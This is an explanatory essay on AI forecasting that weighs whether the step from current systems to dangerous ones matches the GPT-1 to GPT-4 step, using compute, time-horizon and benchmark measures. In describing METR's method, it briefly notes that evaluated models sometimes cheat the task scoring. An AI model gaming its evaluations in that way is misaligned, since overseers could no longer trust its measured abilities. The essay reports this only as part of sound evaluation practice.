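# Is the gap from current AI systems to dangerous ones comparable to the gap from GPT-1 to GPT-4?

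## The four GPT models and the question asked about them

GPT is a series of language models that the American company OpenAI has released since 2018. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far, and writes by repeatedly choosing a likely one. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and a transformer is the kind of neural network the series uses. GPT-1, released in June 2018, wrote short passages of shaky text, while GPT-4, released in March 2023, passed professional exams.

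Some forecasters use the gain in ability from GPT-1 to GPT-4 as a unit, and ask how many more such gains separate current AI systems from dangerous ones, meaning systems able to do harm on a large scale. Forecasters with short timelines and those with long ones disagree on the answer. If about one more gain of that size would be enough, and companies can achieve it with roughly the methods they already have, dangerous systems are probably some years away. If those methods lack several basic ideas, the wait may last decades. The speed of the earlier gain is then little help in estimating it, because nobody knows when the missing ideas will be discovered. A government would need to do different work this year if it expected such systems in 2029 rather than 2055.

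### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

Researchers usually state a model's size as its number of parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. They measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training text | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | 117 million | over 7,000 unpublished books | text prediction, then separate training for each task |
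| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages (40 GB) | text prediction only |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | text prediction only |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | undisclosed | undisclosed amount of public and licensed data | text prediction, then human feedback |

GPT-1 was new in using one network for many tasks. Designers had commonly built a special architecture for each kind of language problem. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a single transformer on books, then trained it further for each task with labelled examples and one small added output layer. The 12 tasks included answering school exam questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the model beat the best earlier result on 9 of them. The training on books helped considerably, since the average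 score fell from 74.7 to 59.9 when the team used the labelled examples alone.

However, every new task still needed its own labelled examples and training run. A side experiment in the same paper suggested a way to avoid this. To find out whether a sentence was approving, the team added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. Results from methods like this improved steadily as training on books continued.

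OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as a "direct scale-up of GPT", with more than ten times the parameters and data. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, tested it on every task without task-specific training. To get a summary, they typed "TL;DR:" after an article. To get a translation, they wrote out some pairs of English and French sentences and left the last pair unfinished. On one reading comprehension test, the model equalled or beat three of four systems that had been trained on more than 127,000 examples. It did poorly on other tasks. Its summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and it correctly answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions, though the smallest version, equivalent to GPT-1, did not get past 1%. It could also write coherent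 prose for a page or more. OpenAI reported that this worked about half the time on familiar subjects, and that the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes making GPT-3 by "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, says that model size and data each increased about a hundredfold. This scaling brought in-context learning, in which the model continues a pattern from examples of a task in the prompt, typically between ten and a hundred, without any change to its parameters. GPT-2 had shown the beginnings of this ability, but its results were far below those of specially trained systems, which GPT-3 sometimes matched. GPT-3 could do arithmetic with three-digit numbers, use an invented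 word after seeing one definition, and write news articles that human judges had difficulty telling from real ones.

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay from GPT-3's second anniversary, recalls a consensus at the time of release that the paper was disappointing, because the model was more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor but made only moderate gains on benchmarks. Two years later, critics complained instead that the result had been obvious all along. This is a reason to be careful with judgements of a step's size made within a month of it.

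OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not give the model's number of parameters, the computing power used or the make-up of the training data, citing competition and safety. Any figure for how these changed from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is therefore an outside estimate. GPT-4 accepted images as well as text, while GPT-3 accepted only text. GPT-4 also did well on exams written for people, including a simulated American bar exam on which OpenAI placed it in the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5, an intermediate model, had scored in the bottom 10%.

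That bar exam result became the best-known fact about GPT-4, but it needs correcting. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez that puts the model at the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July and the 45th percentile of those who qualified as attorneys. On the written parts, it reached only the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys. This is still far beyond GPT-1, which nobody would have considered testing on the exam. GPT-4's abilities were also very uneven. It solved 3 of 45 hard problems from a programming practice site, and OpenAI listed as a limitation that it did not learn from experience.

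OpenAI has since compared answers from successive models to the same prompts, using a 2021 model called text-davinci-001 in place of GPT-3. It asked each model for a limerick about a dog. GPT-1 returned a fragment of a novel in which a woman does not want to lie to someone. GPT-2 produced five unrhymed lines, including "Then I bit and it turned Sunday". The 2021 model rhymed "Rex" with "perplex" but faltered in the last line. GPT-4 wrote a proper limerick about a dog from Peru that danced on a roof, and GPT-5, from 2025, wrote one about a dog from the park.

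OpenAI also asked for a 50-word story about a toaster that becomes sentient. The 2021 model ran past 80 words and broke off mid-sentence, while GPT-4 wrote exactly 50. GPT-2 produced another writing assignment, for a 100-word story on a different subject. This was a plausible continuation, because GPT-2 had only learned to continue pages, and a page that opens with one writing assignment may well go on with the next. So part of the difference is in how well the models follow instructions, which is distinct from knowledge or skill and which OpenAI trained in a separate stage.

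### The stages of training

The stage common to all four models is pretraining. The developer takes a very large collection of text and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives high probability to each token that actually comes next. For GPT-1, Radford and colleagues wrote the quantity to be made as large as possible as

$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \ldots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

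where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can see, and $\Theta$ stands for the parameters. Nothing in the formula mentions translation, arithmetic or law. A model picks these up because they help it to predict text that contains them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback came next. People compare several of the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Further training then rewards the kind of answer that people prefer, or that a second model predicts they would prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, published in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, describes the method's use on GPT-3. The resulting models had the same architecture as GPT-3 but followed explicit instructions more reliably.

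GPT-4 went through both stages, and OpenAI tested how much the human feedback contributed to its exam scores. On multiple-choice questions, the model did about equally well on average with and without the feedback. Judging by that test, the ability came from pretraining, and the feedback made it easier to access.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a central part of training OpenAI's models only after GPT-4. In this method, the model attempts a mathematical problem or a coding task many times, usually writing out its working. A program checks the answer or runs the code, and training makes the kind of attempt that succeeded more likely. GPT-4 could already work in steps if the prompt led it to, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, and OpenAI relied on this for GPT-4's score in school mathematics. OpenAI later trained models to reason well over long stretches. The first,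 o1, appeared in preview in September 2024, a year and a half after GPT-4.

The most recent addition is the tool-using agent. Software around the model lets it issue a command, such as searching the web or running a program, then feeds the result back as new text and prompts the model for the next step. This loop can run for many rounds with little human guidance. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues found in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) that tools played no important part in how the public understood or used GPT-3 and GPT-4. By the release of GPT-4.1 in 2025, OpenAI was presenting its models as a basis for agents. GPT-5.4 can search the web and a user's files, call other programs and operate a computer. It can take in about a million tokens at once, compared with 2,048 for GPT-3.

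The claim that progress since 2018 has needed few new ideas fits the period from GPT-1 to GPT-4 rather well. The models grew, prompts replaced task-by-task training, and training on human feedback was the only stage added. Whether the claim also fits the years since then depends on whether the training behind o1 counts as a new idea. People who agree on the history can still disagree about this, because that training used reinforcement learning, which is much older than GPT-1.

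### What "current" refers to

In the spring of 2023, "current AI systems" meant GPT-4. In 2025 it meant models such as o3 and GPT-5, which had the later kinds of training. By early October 2026 the frontier included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all announced in September (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*; Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*; 9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*).

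Forecasters have made the comparison from each of these starting points, and the meaning of "one more step like GPT-1 to GPT-4 would be dangerous" depends on which one they use. If the step starts from GPT-4, later models have already gone part of the way to the dangerous level, so evidence from 2024 to 2026 can count for or against the claim. If it starts from the models of late 2026, the dangerous level is a good deal higher, and almost nothing has happened yet that could test the claim. Someone who held the 2023 version and now repeats the same words about Astra is making a new forecast with a higher threshold, perhaps for good reasons.

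The reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how much the baseline can matter. New Scientist saw modest gains and a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* objected that such articles did not compare like with like. OpenAI itself claimed that GPT-5 performed better than o3, a model from the same year, with 50 to 80% fewer output tokens, which is a useful but limited improvement. A comparison with GPT-4 is just as valid and shows a larger change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, notes a 25-fold increase in time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

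Version numbers don't help set the baseline. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, each new number meant a much larger model made in much the same way. Afridi and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a system made of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sends each request to one or the other. They argue that models are hard to compare directly because routing, tools and safety training are now part of what people use. A jump of three version numbers from GPT-6 therefore can't be assumed to match the jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

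### Gap, ideas and years

People arguing about the comparison tend to conflate how large the remaining gap is, whether crossing it requires new ideas, and how many years that will take. A confident answer to one of these questions does not settle the other two.

The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Possible measures include training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), benchmark scores and time horizons, and a gap that equals the step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 on one measure may not equal it on another. The size also depends on which dangerous ability is meant. The ability to help an amateur make a pathogen and the ability to run a research laboratory without people may be very different distances from what a given model can do.

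Whether crossing the gap needs new ideas is a question about method, but people use "qualitative leap" to mean both a new kind of ability and the invention behind one. GPT-3's in-context learning shows that a new ability can arrive without much invention. Brown and colleagues turned a weak tendency in GPT-2 into a practical way of using a model, mostly by enlarging what they had. A sceptic who points out that current systems lack some ability altogether has therefore not shown that scale cannot supply it, and an optimist cannot conclude from one ability that arrived with scale that the next one will too.

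The time needed to close a gap in capability depends on money, chips, electricity and luck as well as on the size of the gap. The waits between the four GPT models were about 8, 15 and 34 months, each roughly double the one before, but this doesn't mean that the third advance was four times as large as the first. If another advance took as long after GPT-4 as the one from GPT-1 to GPT-4, it would end in December 2027. A company that spends much faster could make the same advance sooner. Even a small gap could remain for twenty years if closing it takes an idea that nobody has, though that idea may also come soon. Someone can therefore consistently believe that the remaining gap is large, that closing it will take two or three inventions, and that it will close within the decade.

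## The argument that one more step of the same size is enough

People who expect dangerous AI within a few years usually think that the gap is about as large as the one between GPT-1 and GPT-4, that crossing it takes few new ideas, and that companies are already buying most of what they need to cross it. Their argument has four premises.

1. The gain from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came mostly from scale, with few new ideas. (A count of the ideas follows below.)
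2. A similar growth in scale will bring a similar gain in ability. (See "Whether equal growth in scale brings equal growth in ability".)
3. Companies can repeat that growth within years. (See "Whether the growth in compute, data and methods can be repeated".)
4. A gain of that size, starting from today's systems, reaches a dangerous capability. (See "Which capabilities count as dangerous, and how far off each is".)

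If all four claims hold, dangerous systems are years away, not decades. The forecast could still be right if the first step needed several inventions, because researchers might supply the next few at the old rate. Between 2020 and 2025, the people making the argument moved a long way from saying that few new ideas were needed towards saying that researchers would keep supplying them. They also measured the step differently. One compared GPT-2 with GPT-3, another compared GPT-2 with GPT-4, and a third started at GPT-1 and went past GPT-4.

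### No more breakthroughs

Soon after GPT-3 came out in 2020, orthonormal, a pseudonymous writer who builds machine-learning models, made an early version of this argument in *Developmental Stages of GPTs*. The writer was worried about transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. For years it had seemed one or two breakthroughs away. After GPT-3, the writer thought it might need no more breakthroughs, and that "GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it".

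The argument started from how GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 when almost nothing but size had changed. As the networks grew, they mastered grammar, then content (they stopped writing sentences that were grammatical but absurd), and then tone. They stayed on topic for a phrase, then a sentence, then a paragraph. To orthonormal, this looked like a child's developmental stages. If the abilities needed for transformative AI are later stages in the same series, a large enough GPT will reach them without any added structure.

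The post claims only that this is plausible. It doesn't say how many stages remain or how long each would take, and it gives no reason to expect the series to lead all the way to transformative AI. A model needs grammar, tone and coherence to predict text, but a series of such skills could stop well short of the ability to run a laboratory.

orthonormal was more definite about cost, arguing that Google could have paid for a GPT-4 in 2020 if it had wanted one. Training GPT-1 took about 1 petaflop/s-day, which is a quadrillion operations a second for a day. GPT-2 took about 10 and GPT-3 about 3,000. AlphaStar, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind that plays the video game StarCraft, had already used about 30,000 in 2019. GPT-4 eventually came from OpenAI, nearly three years after GPT-3.

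The prediction was about the same kind of network made much larger, so the model OpenAI now sells as GPT-6 hardly tests it. GPT-6 Astra went through two stages of training that GPT-3 did not.

### Counting orders of magnitude

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quantified the argument in "From GPT-4 to AGI", the opening chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He used the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as his unit and compared it to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He then measured what had gone into that improvement in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

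He measures two of his inputs, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, in orders of magnitude and adds them to get effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the reduction in computation from better methods. A new method that reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations counts as one order of magnitude.

| In orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (forecast) |
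|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

The past compute figures come from Epoch AI, which estimated about 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner based his estimate of algorithmic progress on image recognition, where the compute needed to reach a given accuracy fell by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar though less certain rate for language models. Four years at that rate would give 2 orders of magnitude. He lowered this to between 1 and 2 because GPT-3 was simply a larger version of GPT-2 and OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022.

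He expected future gains of half an order of magnitude a year from compute and another half from algorithms. At that rate, the 4.75 years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 would add 4.75 orders of magnitude, close to his best guess of 5, a hundred-thousandfold increase. He concluded that another jump the size of the last one would happen by then.

The two columns differ more in their makeup than in their totals. Compute alone accounted for more than half of the first jump, and perhaps four fifths. That includes a one-off leap of about 2 orders of magnitude in 15 months, when OpenAI went from a modest experiment to filling a whole data centre. In the forecast, compute grows more slowly and algorithms make up much of the difference. So even on Aschenbrenner's own figures, the second jump needs more invention than the first.

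His third input, "unhobbling", does not fit on the scale. It covers inexpensive changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training it on human feedback, letting it work in steps, or giving it tools. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the base GPT-4 completed 5% of a set of agent tasks. With the same underlying network, OpenAI's additional training raised this to 20%, and better training and software brought it to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner expected such gains to turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues by 2027, once models could absorb a company's documents, operate a computer and think for much longer.

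Aschenbrenner thought the largest gain might come from letting models think for longer. At the time, a model could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, roughly what a person thinks in a few minutes, while millions of tokens would correspond to months of work. Experiments on the board game Hex had shown that a program could make up for one order of magnitude less training with about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computing during play. If language models behaved similarly, four orders of magnitude more thinking would help about as much as three orders of magnitude more training, which he compared to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He presented this as a possibility, and nobody knew whether the ratio from Hex would hold for language models.

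He projected that this step would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a system able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He thought the danger would come afterward, when millions of automated researchers might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less and soon produce far more capable systems. He also admitted that progress could stall if companies ran out of training text and found no way around the shortage.

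### How the 2024 forecast has done

The forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it can't be fully judged yet. The inputs have mostly kept up. Epoch AI's estimates in June 2025 were that xAI's Grok 3 had used a little over twice the compute predicted by growth of half an order of magnitude a year, while recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had used between a third and two thirds of the predicted amount. The largest training runs used perhaps 100,000 to 150,000 chips, when the trend predicted 300,000. This lag has since narrowed. Aschenbrenner had expected the largest cluster to draw about 1 gigawatt in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) puts the largest in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, though a data centre may not use all its power for one training run.

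Algorithmic progress is harder to check because companies keep their methods secret. Between GPT-4's release and June 2025, researchers published better ways to adjust parameters, choose training text, and run only part of a network for each token. Together these might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 to 10. Over 27 months, that is 0.24 to 0.44 orders of magnitude a year, below the predicted 0.5. The estimate relies on claims by the methods' inventors, and many such savings disappear in large training runs. But it also leaves out whatever companies found and did not publish.

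Revenue has grown somewhat more slowly than Aschenbrenner projected. He expected a leading company to reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by the middle of 2026. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic's annual run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

He was right about the direction of the models. They now reason before answering, operate computers and work for hours without help, none of which they did well in June 2024. His test was whether they could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and the results so far are mixed. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still chose the priorities. Help Net Security noted in *OpenAI just hit a milestone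 on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to step in on more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

This is a good record for a forecast that many people thought absurd, though the evidence for it comes partly from companies' accounts of their own products. Aschenbrenner was close to right about engineers, and his prediction about researchers has about fifteen months left to come true. His success so far is weaker evidence for scale than it looks, because much of the gain since 2024 came with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked. He had predicted that "a small amount" of reinforcement learning might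 be enough to teach models to plan and correct their mistakes, but it became one of the main stages of training.

### How many new ideas the first step took

Whether GPT-1 became GPT-4 mostly through scale depends on which changes count as new ideas. GPT-2 dropped the separate training stage for each task and added no new stage. GPT-3 was larger. The additions worth counting came after GPT-3, and Situational Awareness roughly estimates how much extra compute most of them were equivalent to.

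The benefit of training on human feedback depends on how it is measured. Human raters preferred a small model with this training to one more than a hundred times larger without it, but GPT-4's exam scores were about the same with and without it. On mathematical and reasoning problems, chain-of-thought prompting helped more than a tenfold increase in compute. The Chinchilla scaling laws, published by DeepMind in 2022, showed that developers should increase a model's parameters and its training text in equal proportion, which reduced the compute needed by a factor of at least 3. A collection of small published changes to the transformer and its training reduced it by another factor of about 6, at least in small models. GPT-4 may well contain other improvements, since OpenAI has not described how it built the model.

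That makes two notable ideas about training, one about prompting, and many refinements. None replaced the transformer or the practice of predicting text. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms supplied roughly a fifth to a third of the growth in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* cites a similar figure from Epoch AI, about a third of the progress in language models since 2014. So the premise holds if "mostly" means roughly two thirds to four fifths.

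One reason not to rely too heavily on this argument is that new ideas were contributing a growing share of the progress. GPT-3 owed very little to new methods, but Aschenbrenner guessed that algorithms supplied roughly half the growth in effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He based this on prices. Under the Chinchilla laws, a model's size should grow by half as many orders of magnitude as its effective compute, and a larger model costs more to run. OpenAI nevertheless charged about the same for GPT-4 as it had for GPT-3, so he inferred that better methods had offset the added cost. He called this calculation naive, and a company can set a price for many other reasons. Still, the estimate is consistent with his forecast that algorithms will contribute a larger share than before.

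The other reason is the starting date. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, a year before GPT-1, and GPT-1 introduced the approach of pretraining one transformer and using it for many tasks. A count that begins with GPT-1 leaves out both. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer alone made training 10 to 50 times more efficient, a gain at least as large as any in the count above except human feedback as judged by raters. A five-year window starting in early 2017 would have made a much less convenient slogan. Still, *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* estimates that the transformer was worth only about 9 to 15 months of progress at the usual pace. If that is right, moving the start date changes the explanation of where progress comes from more than it changes the pace.

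### The school ladder and the objection from data

By 2025 few people making the argument relied on larger pretraining runs alone. Companies could also teach a model to reason through reinforcement learning, let it think longer about each question, or build better software around it for tasks with many steps. These newer methods had a lot of room to grow. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, probably cost about $1 million in computing, and the largest American companies could afford a thousand times as much. Meanwhile, pretraining compute was rising about fourfold a year and better algorithms were making it about three times as effective each year, for a combined twelvefold annual gain. Over five years, that would increase effective compute roughly 250,000-fold, which is again about the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

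Abram Demski defended short timelines that year in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a long written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Both men want research towards AGI to stop, so they were arguing about when AGI would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Demski began with a ladder of school levels comparable to the one in *Situational Awareness*.

| Model | Demski | Aschenbrenner |
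|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | elementary school, in writing | not rated |
| GPT-2 | middle school | preschool |
| GPT-3 | high school | elementary school |
| GPT-4 | undergraduate, in every subject | smart high-school student |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic, March 2024) | graduate school, in every subject | not rated |

Both ladders show steep progress, but they place the same models at different levels. GPT-2 is a middle-school pupil on one and a child who has not started school on the other. Demski acknowledged that these placements are impressions, since GPT-4 did very well on the mathematics section of a college entrance exam but still made mistakes in basic arithmetic. He still thought the comparison was meaningful. If progress continued at a similar pace, he argued, AI would soon surpass the best people in every field, and it would be an "odd coincidence" if progress happened to stop right around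 the human level.

Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence if progress leveled off near human ability, because the models learn by imitating text that people wrote. Progress up to that point would look exactly the same whether or not it was about to level off. Demski agreed that this objection invalidated his argument, at least in the form he had given it.

Every version of the argument that extrapolates a future level of capability from a past curve has the same serious weakness. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, the models were rising towards the level of their training data, so the curve contains no information about what happens above that level.

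Demski's repair was to look at the limit that each stage of training sets on performance. For pretraining, the limit is at best whatever people can produce in large amounts. Training on human feedback raises it, because people can often recognise an answer they could not have written. In practice it rises less than it could, because the model that stands in for the human judges is imperfect and the judges are often in a hurry. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raises the limit again, because a program can check a proof or run code even if no human could have written it. The limit then becomes whatever anyone can test, which may be far above human performance.

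The game of Go provides a precedent. As Aschenbrenner recalls, DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned by imitating expert games, then surpassed the best human players by playing millions of games against itself. But Go has a perfect and instant test of success, which most work lacks. Demski's repair therefore depends on how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, and he assumed only that they would carry over to some extent.

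Demski then described even higher ceilings. A model with all the knowledge in human writing and the ability to reason reliably might reach every conclusion that follows from that knowledge. It might then add whatever it could infer from patterns in the data, and reason onward from there. A commenter pointed out that the first ceiling includes every provable theorem in mathematics, which is more than any real machine could work through. Demski agreed that he should have limited it by the computing power available. With that limit, the idea no longer shows how high the ceiling is, because that depends on how well the model reasons, which was in dispute.

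The two men used the analogy of a dam to describe their remaining disagreement. Demski said the water had been rising exponentially and was now several feet deep, so it was reasonable to worry that it would soon spill over. Benson-Tilsen answered that the water had come from another dam upstream, the store of human text, whose gates were now fully open. He said other dams might open too, but nobody knew how many or when. Demski did not think the first flood was over. He also expected it to burst a second dam, because even an uncreative AI that could find, combine and program every idea researchers had already published would greatly speed up AI research.

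The debate then turned to how often new training methods appear. Demski counted two major changes in recent years, human feedback with ChatGPT in November 2022 and reasoning with o1 in September 2024. At about one every two years, there is time for only one or two more before AI itself would have to start speeding up the search for new methods. He estimated that training runs would grow 568-fold by July 2030, and gave no more than a 10% chance that this growth alone would produce superintelligence, by which he meant AI that does almost everything better than people. By the end of the debate he had lowered his overall estimate for 2030 from about 50% to about 30%.

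Benson-Tilsen still could not see where the 30% came from. He argued that forecasting something within a few years requires evidence that the goal is close and that the laboratories are working on the missing parts. The ladder was supposed to show that the goal was close, but Demski had already agreed that the ladder holds on some dimensions and fails on others that matter.

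## How large the step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 was

Researchers have no agreed unit for AI ability, so the size of the step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 depends on what they measure. They can measure the computing used in training, the length of the tasks a model completes, its combined score on many tests, or the school grade its work resembles. Applying the same four measures to the models released since GPT-4 gives an idea of how much of a second step of that size the field has already taken.

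| Yardstick | Up to GPT-4 | Since GPT-4 | Progress since GPT-4 as a share of the earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 to 6 orders of magnitude, from GPT-1 | 1.4 orders of magnitude, to Grok 4 (July 2025) | about a quarter |
| Time horizon | 6.7 doublings, from GPT-2 | at least 8.1 doublings, to Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | at least 1.2 times |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | no value for GPT-1 | 41 points, to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | unknown, perhaps about equal |
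| School grades (Demski's ladder) | three grades, from GPT-1 | one grade by March 2024, then the grades run out | unknown |

Only training compute and the time horizon have figures for both periods, and their answers differ by a factor of about five.

### Training compute

OpenAI used at most about one petaflop/s-day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, to train GPT-1. Only outside estimates exist for GPT-4, and a middle value in Epoch AI's range is 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 230,000 times as many, a difference of 5.4 orders of magnitude. Since both figures are uncertain, five to six orders of magnitude is a fair summary.

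The growth was fairly even from one version to the next. On Epoch AI's figure for GPT-2, each new version used between about 45 and 80 times as much compute as the one before. (The figure orthonormal used for GPT-2 was about a fifth as large, which would make the jump to GPT-2 smaller and the jump to GPT-3 larger.)

The largest published estimate of training compute for any model since GPT-4 is Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. This is 25 times the figure for GPT-4, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, which is less than the step from one earlier GPT version to the next. Nobody has published an estimate for the closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. If compute kept growing after Grok 4 at the same rate, about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, it would be about 2.2 orders of magnitude above GPT-4 by November 2026, well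 under half of the step from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

Training compute has a true zero and equal units, and the measure covers GPT-1, but it doesn't show how much a model gained from its training. Effective compute is meant to correct for this, but the correction is small if it includes only published methods. Those found between GPT-4's release and June 2025 would add 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude, for a total of about 2 to 2.4. Aschenbrenner's figure for GPT-2 to GPT-4 was 4.5 to 6, so the progress up to mid-2025 is between a third and a half of that. Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses while it works on an answer, which mattered little for GPT-4 but matters a great deal for models that reason at length.

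### Time horizon

Ordinary tests are a poor way to compare models that are years apart. Asterisk magazine reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4 out of 100 on the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark, a well-known test of general knowledge, so later models can score at most 13.6 points higher, however much better they are. But on a test hard enough for the models of 2026, GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both have scored zero, even though GPT-3 was far better.

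*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposes a way to compare models of very different ability. It uses many tasks that vary widely in difficulty, and measures the difficulty of each by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* describes how this common unit puts GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same graph as a model that writes complex programs.

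The procedure has four steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score. There are well over a hundred, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.
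3. It connects the model to software that provides tools, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring.
4. It fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time.

The curve is logistic, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR fits it to the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

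where $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t$ equals $h$ the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are. The model itself usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. A horizon of two hours also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

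*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives GPT-2's time horizon as 2 seconds, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4's as 3.5 minutes. That is a 105-fold increase, or 6.7 doublings, in 49 months. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is a 274-fold increase, or 8.1 doublings, in 36 months. By this measure, progress since GPT-4 was larger than progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and took a year less.

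METR never measured GPT-1 and could hardly have done so with its tasks, because the shortest take a person about 2 seconds, which is already GPT-2's level. GPT-1 came out eight months before GPT-2, and the time horizon was doubling about every seven months, so starting from GPT-1 might add roughly one doubling. The step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 would then be about 7.8 doublings, still slightly less than the progress since GPT-4.

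These figures depend on the choice of tasks and the details of the fitting. GPT-5's figure rose from 137 minutes on the original task set to 214 minutes on the revised one, which had more long tasks and fewer flawed ones. In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, so errors of this size make little difference to a count of seven or eight doublings.

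The upper end of the scale is a bigger problem. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because few of the tasks it was using in May 2026 are longer than that. Earlier measurements were already uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, partly because the human times for many of the long tasks were guesses. Even so, the lowest value in that interval is 6.5 doublings above GPT-4, almost exactly the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The conclusion that the horizon has grown by about as many doublings since GPT-4 therefore doesn't depend on the most doubtful measurements.

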